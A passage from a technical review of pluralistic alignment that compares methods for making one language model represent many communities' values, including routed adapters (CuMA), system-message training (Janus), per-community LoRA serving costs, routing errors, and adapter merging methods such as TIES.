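| One shared adapter (LoRA) | 34.30% (0.254) | 40.06% (0.270) | 32.40% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.25% (0.221) | 45.54% (0.223) | not reported |
| HydraLoRA, several adapters routed by text alone | 46.50% (0.235) | 45.36% (0.279) | 36.24% |
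| CuMA | 50.46% (0.187) | 50.64% (0.188) | 48.10% |

CuMA also did best at writing replies. With GPT-4o as judge, its Qwen3 version beat the untrained model in 78.2% of comparisons on Community Alignment and 76.8% on PRISM. The fully fine-tuned model beat the untrained model in 68.5% and 65.2%. These models were trained with GRPO using rewards from GPT-4o, so the win rates partly measure how well each method learned to produce replies that GPT-4o rates highly.

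### Does the theorem describe a language model?

Cultural sparsity is a very strong condition. With a width of 4,096, typical for models of this size, it requires the centres of two groups to be much more than 64 standard deviations apart. Groups that far apart would have practically no answers in common, but real communities do share answers. In the running example, one in five members of B agrees with A's majority, and the survey answers of Americans and Japanese that Sorensen and colleagues used overlapped heavily. Distances inside a model could be larger than distances between survey answers, but Sun and colleagues report no measurements of the distances inside the model or of the gradients they blame for the collapse.

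The single bell curve is a second problem. A language model gives each possible answer its own probability, so its distribution can have several peaks. Suppose everyone in one community picks 1 on a five-point scale and everyone in another community of the same size picks 5. A bell curve fitted to all of them is centred on 3, which nobody chose. A language model trained on the same answers without labels would output 1 about half the time and 5 the other half. This is still collapse in the sense used here, because both communities get the same distribution, but the model doesn't output a middle answer.

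The theorem also assumes that the model fits one distribution to everybody, as it would without a label, but the dense models in the experiments apparently had one. The prompts described in the paper's appendix include the user's age, country, religion and other attributes, and the appendix describes each dataset's training data without distinguishing between methods. A model given these prompts receives a different input for each profile, and the proof doesn't rule out its learning a different distribution for each. The claim that dense models must collapse therefore rests on the experiments.

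### Was the shared adapter trained well enough?

One result in those experiments is suspicious. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model with one adapter trained on half a million survey answers scored 34.30%, while the untrained model with only a persona prompt scored 37.06%. That much training data should have produced a higher score.

A learning rate that was too low could explain this. Sun and colleagues give one rate for each base model, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Qwen3 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama, and mention no separate rate for the LoRA baseline. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters learn best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. According to the company's *LoRA Primer*, people who switch to adapters often keep the old rate by mistake.

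A poorly chosen learning rate can greatly reduce accuracy. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained adapters for mathematics on Gemma-3-1B. With 16 examples per step, accuracy was 11.16% at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 20.00% at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Once they had tuned the rate for each method, ordinary LoRA and nine more elaborate versions of it scored within one or two percentage points of each other. They also checked 64 earlier papers on such versions and found that 46 had used a single fixed rate. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar effect for an adapter on LLaMA-2-7B, with average accuracy of 66.2% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 77.6% at 2 × 10⁻⁴.

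The CuMA results fit this explanation. Full fine-tuning reached almost the same accuracy on both base models, but the shared adapter was 5.5 points behind it on Qwen3 and 11 points behind on Llama, where the rate was a quarter as high. Where the adapters were placed may also have contributed. CuMA's adapters act only on attention layers, and the size of the LoRA baseline suggests that it had the same placement. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters do worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of parameters.

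A comparison at several learning rates would be needed to show that the baseline was undertrained. CuMA apparently trained its own adapters at the same low rates and still did well, so the rates can't account for its whole lead. The size of its adapters can't either. In a smaller version of CuMA, the eight adapters together have about as many parameters as the single LoRA adapter, judging by the published counts, and the router adds roughly three times that number. That version still reached 48.90% on Llama.

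Full fine-tuning is the better comparison because the reported rates are plausible for it. CuMA leads it by 5.2 points on Llama and 5.1 on Qwen3, and leads the shared adapter by 16.2 and 10.6. The five-point lead suggests that routing by profile helps, but full fine-tuning, which uses one set of dense weights, already gains 13 to 14 points over the untrained models.

### Did the dense models collapse?

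Sun and colleagues cite entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, as evidence of collapse. On WorldValuesBench, the dense models had an entropy of about 1.38 and CuMA had 1.17. Giving four options equal probability would produce almost the same entropy as the dense models had (ln 4 ≈ 1.386). A model that mixes strongly opposed communities would have high entropy, but so would an adapter that had barely learned the task.

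High entropy can also be correct, since a faithful variant is as divided as its community. Judging whether 1.17 is too high or too low requires the entropy of the human answers. Low entropy doesn't rule out collapse either, because entropy measures the spread within a variant, not the separation between variants.

A better test is how much the answers depend on the profile, which can be measured as the entropy of the answers pooled over all communities minus the average entropy within each community. In the running example, a perfect pair of variants has a pooled entropy of 0.69 and an average entropy of 0.41, a difference of 0.28. For a collapsed pair, the difference is zero, whether the shared answer is confident or uncertain.

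The experiment with new profiles provides some evidence of this kind. Sun and colleagues removed certain combinations of attributes, such as age, sex and education within a country, from the training data, then tested the models on them. On Qwen3, accuracy fell by 2.54 points for CuMA, 7.66 for the shared adapter and 14.54 for P-Tuning v2, a dense method that trains vectors placed before the input. They present this as a success for CuMA's router, but it also counts against the claim that dense models collapse. A fully collapsed model ignores the profile, so it should do about equally well on new and familiar profiles unless the new ones are harder. CuMA's small loss suggests that they aren't much harder. The dense models' answers must therefore have depended on the profile, but in a way that carried over poorly to new combinations, which looks more like memorisation than averaging.

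The test covers only new combinations from countries in the training data, so it doesn't show that CuMA could serve a country or religious community missing from that data.

Sun and colleagues removed one component at a time from CuMA on Qwen3, and these ablations help locate the source of CuMA's advantage.

| Version of CuMA | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.64% | 0.188 |
| All eight adapters active for every token | 48.08% | 0.227 |
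| Router without the profile | 47.08% | 0.197 |
| Router without the profile, and no balancing term | 45.26% | 0.266 |
| Generic prompt instead of the profile | 44.26% | 0.306 |
| No routing and no profile in the prompt | 32.15% | 0.352 |

Removing the profile from the router lowered accuracy by 3.56 points and hardly changed the distance from the human distribution. Removing it from the prompt lowered accuracy by 6.38 points and increased that distance by more than half. Both routes carry information about the user, but the model depended more on the prompt. Without the profile in either place, accuracy fell almost to the level of the untrained model, which agrees with the simple calculation about labels. This is lower than expected, though, because a model that had learned only the most common answer to each question should have gained some accuracy from training.

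Activating all eight adapters at once lowered performance by 2.56 points. Sun and colleagues call this version effectively dense because every adapter contributes to every answer, but it still outperformed full fine-tuning. Sharing weights between communities seems to reduce fidelity somewhat without merging the variants into one.

The router learned to treat values differently from other subjects. Different demographic groups shared 76.4% of their active adapters on school mathematics but 18.2% on values questions. Two random choices of two adapters out of eight would overlap by 25% on average, so the router separated the groups more than chance would. The trained system therefore uses different weights for different groups. Testing whether it needs to would require a comparison with a well-tuned dense model that receives the profile both in the prompt and as a vector, as CuMA does.

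### One model, 197,000 system messages

A second line of work relies entirely on the label and makes it as detailed as possible. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024), Lee, Park and colleagues trained Janus, a single 7-billion-parameter model, to follow descriptions of what a user values. A system message is the part of the prompt where a developer describes how the model should behave. Many open models had been trained with only one system message, usually a sentence about being a helpful assistant, and they followed unfamiliar ones badly in early tests.

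To make the training data, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three different sets of preferences for each of 65,653 user requests, turned each set into a system message, and wrote a reply to match it. This produced 196,956 system messages, built from 797,904 descriptions of what makes a reply good. Because each request has three messages and three replies, the model can predict the right reply only by using the message.

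Lee and colleagues tested Janus on 921 new combinations of message and request. Human raters judged its reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 66.4% of comparisons, but the paper's introduction gives 57.9% and names another version of GPT-4, so the exact figure is uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo, scoring replies from 1 to 5, gave Janus 4.17, a standard assistant of the same size 3.93, and a Llama 3 model ten times as large 4.39. Janus also did slightly better than a similar-sized Llama 3 model on three ordinary tests of helpfulness, so learning to follow many messages did not reduce its general usefulness.

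Two comparisons by Lee and colleagues bear directly on interference. When they trained on the same varied replies but left out the system messages, the score fell from 4.17 to 4.01. This compares labelled with unlabelled training in a real model, and the result is in the expected direction. A version trained on one third of the data scored 4.14, so tripling both the data and the number of system messages did no measurable harm. Because both increased together, the extra data may have hidden a small harm from the extra system messages.

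The 197,000 descriptions used to train Janus fall under four headings: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. Most of them concern how to present an answer, such as whether to include code or how much the reader already knows, so they don't amount to 197,000 value configurations. Two users can want very different explanations of a recipe without disagreeing about anything that matters to either of them. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote all the training replies, so they can differ only as far as that model distinguishes between the preferences.

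The benchmark is also a weak measure of separation. When Lee and colleagues removed the system message at test time, Janus's score fell only slightly, even though the judge still scored its replies against the preferences in that message, so general quality must account for most of the score. Janus's three replies to the same request shared less wording than GPT-4 Turbo's (an average overlap of 0.23 compared with 0.28), but different wording can express the same position.

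Janus does show that one set of weights can learn a general procedure for turning a description into a matching reply. The prompt supplies each configuration, so the model doesn't have to store them, and the number of descriptions it can follow has no obvious upper limit. Its fidelity depends on how much the description conveys and on what the model already knows about the people described. The fully fine-tuned baseline in the later CuMA experiments in effect tests the same method on real people's answers, and it achieved most of CuMA's gain over the untrained model.

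### What multilingual models suggest about scale

Neither study measured how much larger a model has to be for each community added, but researchers have measured this for languages. They have known since at least 2019 that adding languages to a model of fixed size can worsen its predictions in each language, an effect called the curse of multilinguality.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put numbers on it with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For a model with N parameters and K languages, trained on D tokens of each language, they describe the loss in one language as

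L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β.

L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The fitted exponents are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Quadrupling the number of languages increases the second term by about 16%, since 4^0.11 = 1.16. It also reduces the third by about 5%, because training on one language helps the model with others to some extent.

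To serve four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model needs to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The required size grows as the number of languages to the power 0.24, so each new language requires fewer additional parameters than the one before. By this formula, going from 10 languages to 11 takes 2.3% more parameters, and going from 100 to 101 takes 0.24% more. Serving a hundred times as many languages would take a model about three times as large. Total computation still grows almost in proportion to the number of languages, because each one adds its own training text.

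Languages differ widely around this average. Longpre and colleagues estimated how much each of 38 languages helped or hindered each of the others when a model of 2 billion parameters learned two at once. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other. Negative scores mean interference, and pairs that shared a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that didn't. One language often helped another without being helped as much in return, and across all pairs the benefit in one direction did not predict the benefit in the other. If communities behaved similarly, the performance lost by adding one would depend on which others the model already served, and the number of communities would predict it poorly.

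In one respect, the analogy probably overstates the resources needed to add value configurations. A model learning a new language must learn its vocabulary and grammar, whereas a community's survey answers fit in a few thousand bits. Longpre and colleagues also derived their law from models trained from scratch, but a developer usually adds value configurations to a model that already knows the language and something about the culture.

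The analogy is too optimistic in other respects. A Swahili sentence is recognizably Swahili, so multilingual training always has a label, but two communities can ask the same question in the same English words and want opposite answers. Without a label, making the model larger won't separate them. The law also assumes equal amounts of text for every language, and a small community has far less text than a large one.

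Another difficulty is that the training loss averages over every token. A model that can't write Swahili makes errors in almost every word, whereas a model that gives the wrong community's answer may get only the yes or no wrong and predict the rest of the reply well. Chae and colleagues found that complete collapse between countries barely changed the average error of simulated survey answers, and it would have even less effect on an average over all the words of a reply. A scaling law for value configurations would therefore have to track fidelity and separation as the number of communities grows, since the training loss could keep falling while the variants converged.

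## Separate adapters on one frozen model

When several communities share one set of weights, training for one can interfere with the others because it changes weights they all use. A developer can prevent this by freezing the base model and training a separate adapter for each community. These adapters can't overwrite each other, and they take little storage. But they all depend on the same base model, on something to choose the right adapter, and sometimes on a conversation that another adapter has already processed.

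### What separate adapters still share

Training one adapter doesn't change the frozen base model or the other adapters, so it causes no interference as long as only one adapter is active at a time and each conversation starts afresh. The variants still share everything the base model learned, so if it misunderstands a religious term, every variant will too, unless its adapter corrects the mistake. On a question unlike anything in the communities' training data, the adapters may change little, and the variants may all collapse to the base model's default answer even without interference.

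In *LRAgent*, Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026) measured how much computation adapters share. They gave the same text to three adapters, trained for planning, using tools and revising answers, on each of two 8-billion-parameter models. They then compared part of the key-value cache, which holds a model's intermediate results for text it has already read. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.96 on one model and 0.92 on the other. For the adapters' own contributions, it was only 0.05 and 0.02. Each adapter made a small change to a largely shared computation, and these changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The adapters were trained for tasks rather than communities, and similarity inside the network doesn't show how much the answers differ.

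### What a million adapters would cost

The rank-16 adapter considered earlier, for a model with 7 billion parameters, has about 40 million parameters. At two bytes each, it takes up 80 MB. A million communities would need

1,000,000 × 80 MB = 80 TB,

plus 14 GB for the one base model. This fits on a few large hard drives, whereas a million full copies of the model would take 14,000 TB. Rank-1 adapters would need only about 5 TB. Larger base models need larger adapters, though. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, assume that an adapter is about 1% of the size of its model, or 2 GB for a 200-gigabyte model. A million of those would take 2,000 TB.

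Memory on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model is much scarcer. An 80 GB GPU holding the 7-billion-parameter model has 66 GB left, enough for 825 adapters of 80 MB each, but it must also store a key-value cache for every current conversation. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) measured 940 MB of cache for 8,192 tokens with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. That is about as much memory as a dozen adapters use. When the adapters that users need don't all fit, some requests must wait for memory to become free, which causes substantial delays according to *InfiniLoRA* (2026).

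Using many adapters also slows the computation. GPUs are efficient when they apply the same weights to many requests at once. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that requests for different adapters can be batched this way for the base model's part of each layer, W₀x, but not for the adapter's part, BAx. Specialised code can process several adapters in one batch, but this still adds time. *EpiLoRA* (2026) reports that one adapter added 1.9 milliseconds per token in vLLM, a program for serving language models, and 0.4 milliseconds in its own faster system, which was still 9% to 14% slower than running the model without an adapter. *LoRazor* (2026) found that vLLM handled fewer requests per second as the number of different adapters grew.

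Mixing adapters of different sizes makes this worse, because common serving code sets the amount of work by the highest rank in the batch. When Jaiswal and colleagues served a rank-8 and a rank-128 adapter together, the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests waited at least 84% longer for their first token than on a server with only rank-8 adapters. If one community gets a large adapter, others on the same server may get slower answers, though the content of those answers stays the same.

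### How many adapters systems have served

S-LoRA, a 2023 system, made it practical to serve thousands of adapters from one base model. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, it keeps the adapters in a server's main memory and copies only the active ones to the GPU. They also analysed a week of traffic in October 2025 at an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in use. For one popular base model, the five busiest adapters received over 70% of the requests, and each of the others received less than 1%.

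The largest number of adapters comes from *MinT* (2026), Mind Lab's system for training and serving them. Mind Lab built a catalogue of a million rank-1 adapters for a model with 30 billion parameters, then served selections from it on one server with four GPUs.

| Where the adapters were | Number |
|---|---|
| Catalogue in storage | 1,000,000 |
| Memory of one server, under heavy demand | about 550 |
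| One batch on the GPUs | 64 |

With 64 adapters already in memory and two requests per second, every user received a first token within five seconds. At four requests per second, only 72.1% did. The server loaded adapters from storage one at a time, at about 1.4 seconds each, so the wait for the last of 16 was 23 seconds. Combining each adapter's many small files into fewer large ones made loading more than eight times as fast. Another remedy, described in the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), is to predict which adapters users will request and load them in advance.

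If communities produced traffic like that company's, the adapters of large communities would usually be in memory already. Members of small communities would more often have to wait, for a few seconds at moderate load. The *MinT* serving tests measured loading and speed, not how differently the adapters answered, so a catalogue of a million adapters is no evidence that a model can hold a million distinct value configurations.

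### When the system picks the wrong adapter

If users say which community they belong to, the system can look up the matching adapter. Otherwise a router has to infer the community, and its mistakes can reintroduce the problems that separate weights prevent.

Routing errors can erase the separation between the two communities in the earlier example even if both adapters are perfect. If the router picks the wrong adapter for a share ε of requests, members of A get yes with probability 0.9 − 0.7ε and members of B with probability 0.2 + 0.7ε. The error for each group is therefore 0.7ε, and the separation is 1 − 2ε. With 10% of requests misrouted, the error is 0.07 and the separation is 0.80. With 50% misrouted, the separation is zero.

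With more communities, the error for community a is at most

Σ_j P(router picks j for a member of a) × TV(h_j, h_a).

The router therefore does little harm when it confuses two communities that mostly agree. Adding a community can interfere with existing ones if the router sends some of their requests to the new adapter. For example, if 40% of a new community C says yes and the router starts sending a tenth of A's requests to C's adapter, A's error rises from 0 to 0.05 under the formula.

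*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* measured both the benefit of separate adapters and the cost of routing errors, using facts instead of values. The researchers first split an invented phone book of 64,000 tokens into eight parts and trained a rank-4 adapter on each. They also trained one rank-32 adapter, with as many parameters as the eight combined, on the whole book. The eight small adapters remained highly accurate when the correct one was always chosen, but the single large adapter could not hold all the entries.

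They then tested a realistic router on 15 research papers, with one adapter per paper. The router compared an embedding of the question (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) with embeddings of the papers. This setup performed worse than one adapter trained on all 15 papers. Routing also did worse on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts, where Llama-3.1-8B answered 42.4% correctly with a single adapter and 37.8% with routed ones. Three routers that worked from individual tokens scored even lower, at 33.7% to 36.3%. Merging the three most likely adapters recovered some of the loss.

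Routing by value is probably harder than routing by topic, because members of two communities may ask for advice in identical words, while a question about a research paper contains words from that paper. A demographic profile, such as the one CuMA's router receives, supplies some of the missing information. Routing mistakes may also be harder to notice, because an adapter for the wrong community can still give a fluent and reasonable answer.

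### Switching adapters during a conversation

Some systems change adapters mid-conversation, for example when one part of an agent plans and another writes code. To save time, they may keep the key-value cache that the previous adapter helped compute. Das and Roy (2026) argue in *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* that one adapter can then disturb the next, even though their weights are separate.

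They call this sequential subspace interference. An adapter's contribution BAx is always a combination of the columns of B, so a rank-r adapter can change a layer's output in at most r independent directions. Together, these directions form a subspace. If the columns of each B are perpendicular and have length 1, the overlap between adapters i and j is

‖B_iᵀB_j‖_F,

the square root of the sum of the squared entries of B_iᵀB_j. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and √r if they are identical. Das and Roy believe that ordinary training draws adapters towards the same dominant directions of the base model, so that traces of one task in the cache affect the next.

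Their method, AURA, trains adapters in sequence and adds a penalty to the loss of each new adapter k:

λ Σ_j ‖B_kᵀB_j‖_F²,

where the sum runs over the earlier adapters. They used four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and rank-64 adapters. The table gives the accuracy on the last task of each sequence.

| Sequence of tasks | Last task with no history | Ordinary adapters | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|
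| Mathematics, following instructions, truthful answers | 58.4% | 35.1% | 58.1% |
| Summaries, questions about a text | 64.2% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Python code, common sense | 62.1% | 38.5% | 61.9% |

AURA reduced the overlap between the mathematics and truthfulness adapters from about 1.29 to less than 0.03. Overlap grew with rank under ordinary training, but with AURA it stayed close to zero and was only about 0.12 at rank 256. However, when the penalty strength λ exceeded 2, the share of performance retained on the earlier task fell from 99% to as little as 62%.

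The overlap figures don't establish that the adapters converged on the same directions. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an overlap of about r/√d. At rank 64 and width 4,096, random subspaces would score about 1.0 and identical ones would score 8. If Das and Roy scaled the columns as their formula assumes, an overlap of 1.29 is only slightly above chance. Chance also explains why overlap grows with rank, since doubling r doubles r/√d.

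The accuracy losses are large, but the cache may not be their only cause. Das and Roy kept the earlier adapters active while they trained the later ones, so these were not fully separate variants. In a longer sequence, ordinary training on four more tasks reduced performance in mathematics from 98% to 68%. A frozen mathematics adapter, used alone in a new conversation, would have kept its original score. The comparison in the table also removed the entire history, so the loss of about 23 points includes any effect of unrelated text in the conversation. A better control would keep the text and recompute the cache with the new adapter.

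Rajput ran a comparison of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, keeping the prompt the same and changing only whether the base model or the adapter computed the cache. Using the base model's cache lowered mathematics accuracy by 4.6 percentage points with one adapter and by 0.8 with another trained from a different starting point. Only the first difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. On questions about a text, the score did not fall at 700 tokens, but it fell by 6.6 points at about 2,000 tokens and by 4.5 at about 8,000. A cache from a different adapter might lower scores more than one from the base model, but these results suggest that the cache alone lowers them by much less than 23 points.

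A developer can avoid the problem by recomputing the cache after a switch. In Rajput's tests, this took about half a second for 8,192 tokens, compared with 0.03 seconds to start answering from an existing cache. Recomputing doesn't remove the earlier text, so any advice the model gave with community A's adapter is still part of its input after the switch to B's. Starting a new conversation removes both the text and the cache.

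### Six community models and one shared writer

The experiments described so far used adapters for tasks, facts or speed tests. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained adapters to represent communities. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six collections of news and social media posts from the political left, centre and right, with one adapter for each collection. The resulting community models wrote comments on a question, and a separate, usually larger language model used them to write the final answer.

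For steerable pluralism, the separate model reads all six comments, selects the one that best reflects the requested value or group, and uses that comment as context for its answer. Feng and colleagues first tested whether the model could judge if a given value supported an action, opposed it, or could do either. They then tested whether it could choose the most common survey answer of an American group defined by an attribute such as party, religion or income. The table gives results for separate models that had been through post-training. For the first test, it reports balanced accuracy, which weights the three possible judgements equally.

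| Method | Judging by a value, ChatGPT | Group survey answers, ChatGPT | Group survey answers, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model alone | 53.9% | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| With a prompt for pluralism | 55.5% | 48.9% | 45.6% |
| One community model, chosen in advance | 45.4% | 46.0% | 40.3% |
| Modular Pluralism | 68.7% | 56.4% | 50.8% |

Choosing one community model in advance was worse than using none. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), which used the same baseline, explains that the main model makes this choice based on the scenario. In Modular Pluralism, the choice comes after the community models have written their comments, which probably makes it easier to find the relevant one. But every community model must then answer every question, which is practical for six communities but not for a million.

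The survey test covered many more groups than there were community models. There were only six models, so answering a question about a religious group, for example, meant using a comment from a model trained on political text. The largest improvement was for political parties, as expected from the training data. The score counts only the most common answer in each group, so it can't show how well the variants reproduced disagreement within groups, or whether the variants differed from each other as much as the groups did.

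The advantage didn't carry over to health questions. When *VITAL* (2025) tested Modular Pluralism on them, plain prompting covered the range of reasonable views better on every model and was the better method overall. *VITAL* also found that the community models' comments left out some viewpoints. An adapter trained on a community's political writing may therefore contain little that helps with medical decisions, even though it never interferes with the other adapters.

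### Adapters for single users

The same approach can be applied to individuals. One PEFT Per User, a method from 2024, gives each person a private adapter trained on their own history. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) argues for sharing most of the trained weights and keeping only a small set of numbers per person. It projects that this design would take a total of 151 MB for 1,024 users, compared with 18 GB and 22 GB for two methods that keep a larger module for each person.

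Sharing weights across users saves storage but gives up some of the protection against interference that separate adapters provide. If the developer retrains the shared weights to accommodate new users, the model's answers to existing users can change. To prevent this, the developer must freeze the shared weights before adding new users.

### Adapters made from a description

Instead of training an adapter for each community, a developer can also train one hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another, and then use it to generate each adapter. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 method in which a hypernetwork takes representations of a task description and of a position in the base model, and produces the adapter weights for that position. Profile-to-PEFT applies the idea to user profiles.

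*vSFT* (2026) points out that developers can then store and edit the descriptions as text and generate adapters only when needed. At the 1,700 bits estimated earlier for a 100-token prompt, a million descriptions would take about 0.2 GB, plus the storage for one hypernetwork, compared with 80 TB for a million adapters.

A generated adapter may occupy 80 MB, but it can hold no more information specific to its community than the description it was generated from. Two communities with the same description get the same adapter. Any other information about them has to come from what the hypernetwork or the base model learned in training, which may include little about a small community.

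Generated adapters may also be less distinct than trained ones. *Latent Merger* (2026) compared the two kinds using adapters that each represented a document. The separately trained adapters had almost no direction in common, while the generated ones shared a strong one, even after the researchers scaled all adapters to the same size. This shared direction might be what every document adapter needs to work. It would be worrying for communities if a shared direction made their variants give the same answers, but finding out would require an experiment that measures those answers.

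Evidence on people outside the training data comes from writing style. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) generated adapters for new authors from embeddings of a few examples of their writing. These adapters recovered nearly half of the available range in style accuracy. A single shared adapter recovered about 79% when given the examples directly, but its texts scored much worse on the study's measure of quality. The comparison isn't equal, because the shared adapter could copy phrases that the embeddings didn't preserve, but it does suggest that compressing examples into an adapter loses details that a model could use if given the examples themselves.

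*Zhyper* (2025) comes closer to value configurations by generating adapters from descriptions of cultures. It tests them on regions left out of training, using multiple-choice questions about culture. Correct answers would show that an adapter brings out knowledge of an unfamiliar region, but not that the adapted model gives advice based on that region's values, or that the variants for two unseen regions differ as much as their people do.

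### How much data a small community has to supply

Sampling error limits how accurately a survey can measure a community's views. If a community is evenly divided on a yes/no question, a random sample of 100 members misses the true share by about 4 percentage points on average, and a sample of 1,000 misses it by 1.3 points. With only 100 respondents, a developer can't tell whether a 4-point difference between a variant and the survey comes from an error in the variant or in the survey.

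Training may need more data than that. In experiments by Eldagla and colleagues, 50 choices from one person didn't improve predictions of that person's later choices. If 100 members of a community made 50 choices each, the developer could pool 5,000 examples, but pooling helps only where the members have something in common. The choices also have to cover the subjects people will ask for advice about, as the health results for Modular Pluralism illustrate.

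A hypernetwork could generate an adapter for a new community from only a written description, but testing the adapter would take as much data as before. To measure its fidelity, the developer still has to ask a sample of the community's members questions that were not used to write the description.

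## Combining several configurations at once

Loading one adapter at a time is enough for a user who belongs to a single community, but most people belong to several. A Catholic nurse in Manila may want advice that reflects her religion, profession and country. A single request can also concern more than one community, as when parents of different religions ask how to bring up their child. Serving these users means activating several configurations at once, which can interfere with each other even if the developer trained them separately.

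### What a combined variant should answer

The answers of two communities don't determine the answers of the people who belong to both. In the running example, 90% of community A and 20% of community B say yes. Suppose the people who belong to both make up a tenth of each community. All of them or none of them could say yes without changing either percentage, so the midpoint, 55%, is only a guess at how many of them do.

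To find the right figure, a developer has to ask people who belong to both communities. This becomes impractical because 20 communities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If configurations could be combined reliably, 20 configurations would be enough. For the parents of different religions, there is no population to match, so somebody has to decide whether the model should present both views or look for a compromise.

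### Adding weight changes together

The simplest way to combine fine-tuned models is task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. As Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, describe it, the developer subtracts the original weights from those of each fine-tuned model and adds up the differences. An adapter already is such a difference, Δ_i = B_iA_i, so the merged weights are

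W = W₀ + Σ λ_i Δ_i,

where λ_i sets the strength of adapter i. The merged model is as small and fast as a single one.

The one-weight model from before outputs yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the base model has z = 0, A's adapter must add 2.20 to z to reach 90%, and B's must subtract 1.39 to reach 20%. With both at full strength, z is 0.81 and the model outputs yes 69% of the time. Each adapter alone had no error, so the interference is 0.21 for A and 0.49 for B. With both at half strength, the model outputs yes 60% of the time rather than 55%, the midpoint of the two targets, because merging averages z and not the probabilities.

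The choice of strength matters more as the number of adapters grows. If N weight changes are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is √N times as long as each one. With 48 adapters, the sum is about seven times as long, which may take the model far from any tested weights. Averaging the changes keeps the total small, but applies each adapter at 1/48 of its strength.

Developers sometimes merge the two thin matrices separately, which introduces another error. For two adapters, the product is

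(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁,

and nobody trained the last two terms. In a test with 48 language adapters by Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *LORASPACE*, a method that combined the matrices in this way scored 43.6, and one that combined the adapters' outputs scored 53.6.

### Sign conflicts and TIES

Two adapters often change the same weight in opposite directions. TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, handles these sign conflicts in three steps:

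1. Keep only the largest entries of each weight change and set the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up what remains and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the entries that have this sign.

In the following example, three adapters change four weights, and step 1 keeps the two largest entries of each adapter.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
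| Adapter A | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Adapter B | −0.6 | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Adapter C | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Plain average | +0.13 | +0.43 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| TIES | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 | 0 |

In the plain average, the changes to weights 1 and 3 nearly cancel. TIES preserves a large change to each, but only by discarding B's change to weight 1 and A's change to weight 3. This can work well for skills, because a network often has several ways to perform a task and may not need every change. But when communities disagree, the discarded change may be what distinguishes one of them. In the yes/no example, TIES would keep A's +2.20 and discard B's −1.39. The merged model would answer yes 90% of the time, with no error for A and an error of 0.70 for B.

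### When merging causes no interference

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, state a formal condition for merging without interference, which they call weight disentanglement. Let τ_i be the weight change for task i, α_i its strength and D_i the set of inputs that belong to the task, and assume that these sets don't overlap. The model is disentangled if its output can be written as

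f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_i τ_i) = g₀(x) + Σ g_i(x; α_i τ_i),

where g_i is zero for every input outside D_i, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the sets. For an input from task A, only g_A remains, so the other weight changes have no effect on it. The condition therefore requires the effects of the weight changes to add up, and each effect to be confined to its own inputs.

Ortiz-Jimenez and his co-authors studied image classifiers, where one task might be recognising traffic signs and another classifying satellite photographs. The inputs for such tasks don't overlap, but those of two communities often do. If members of A and B ask a question in the same words, it belongs to both D_A and D_B. As in joint training, a community label can distinguish A's question from B's, and each adapter could in principle learn to respond only to its own label. The condition still doesn't specify how the model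 should answer someone who belongs to both communities, because her questions have both labels.

Even adapters that don't conflict can fail to combine. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on invented marriages and another on where the spouses lived, then asked where a person's spouse lived. With only these two adapters, models of up to 70 billion parameters were right less than 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified one-layer network, adding the two adapters mixes the two stored answers instead of reasoning from one to the other. Including a third adapter trained on the complete question improved the results, though they were not always good. The experiment tested facts rather than values, but the nurse's view of end-of-life care may similarly depend on how her faith bears on her professional duties, which neither a Catholic adapter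 nor a nursing adapter would contain.

### How quality changes with the number of adapters

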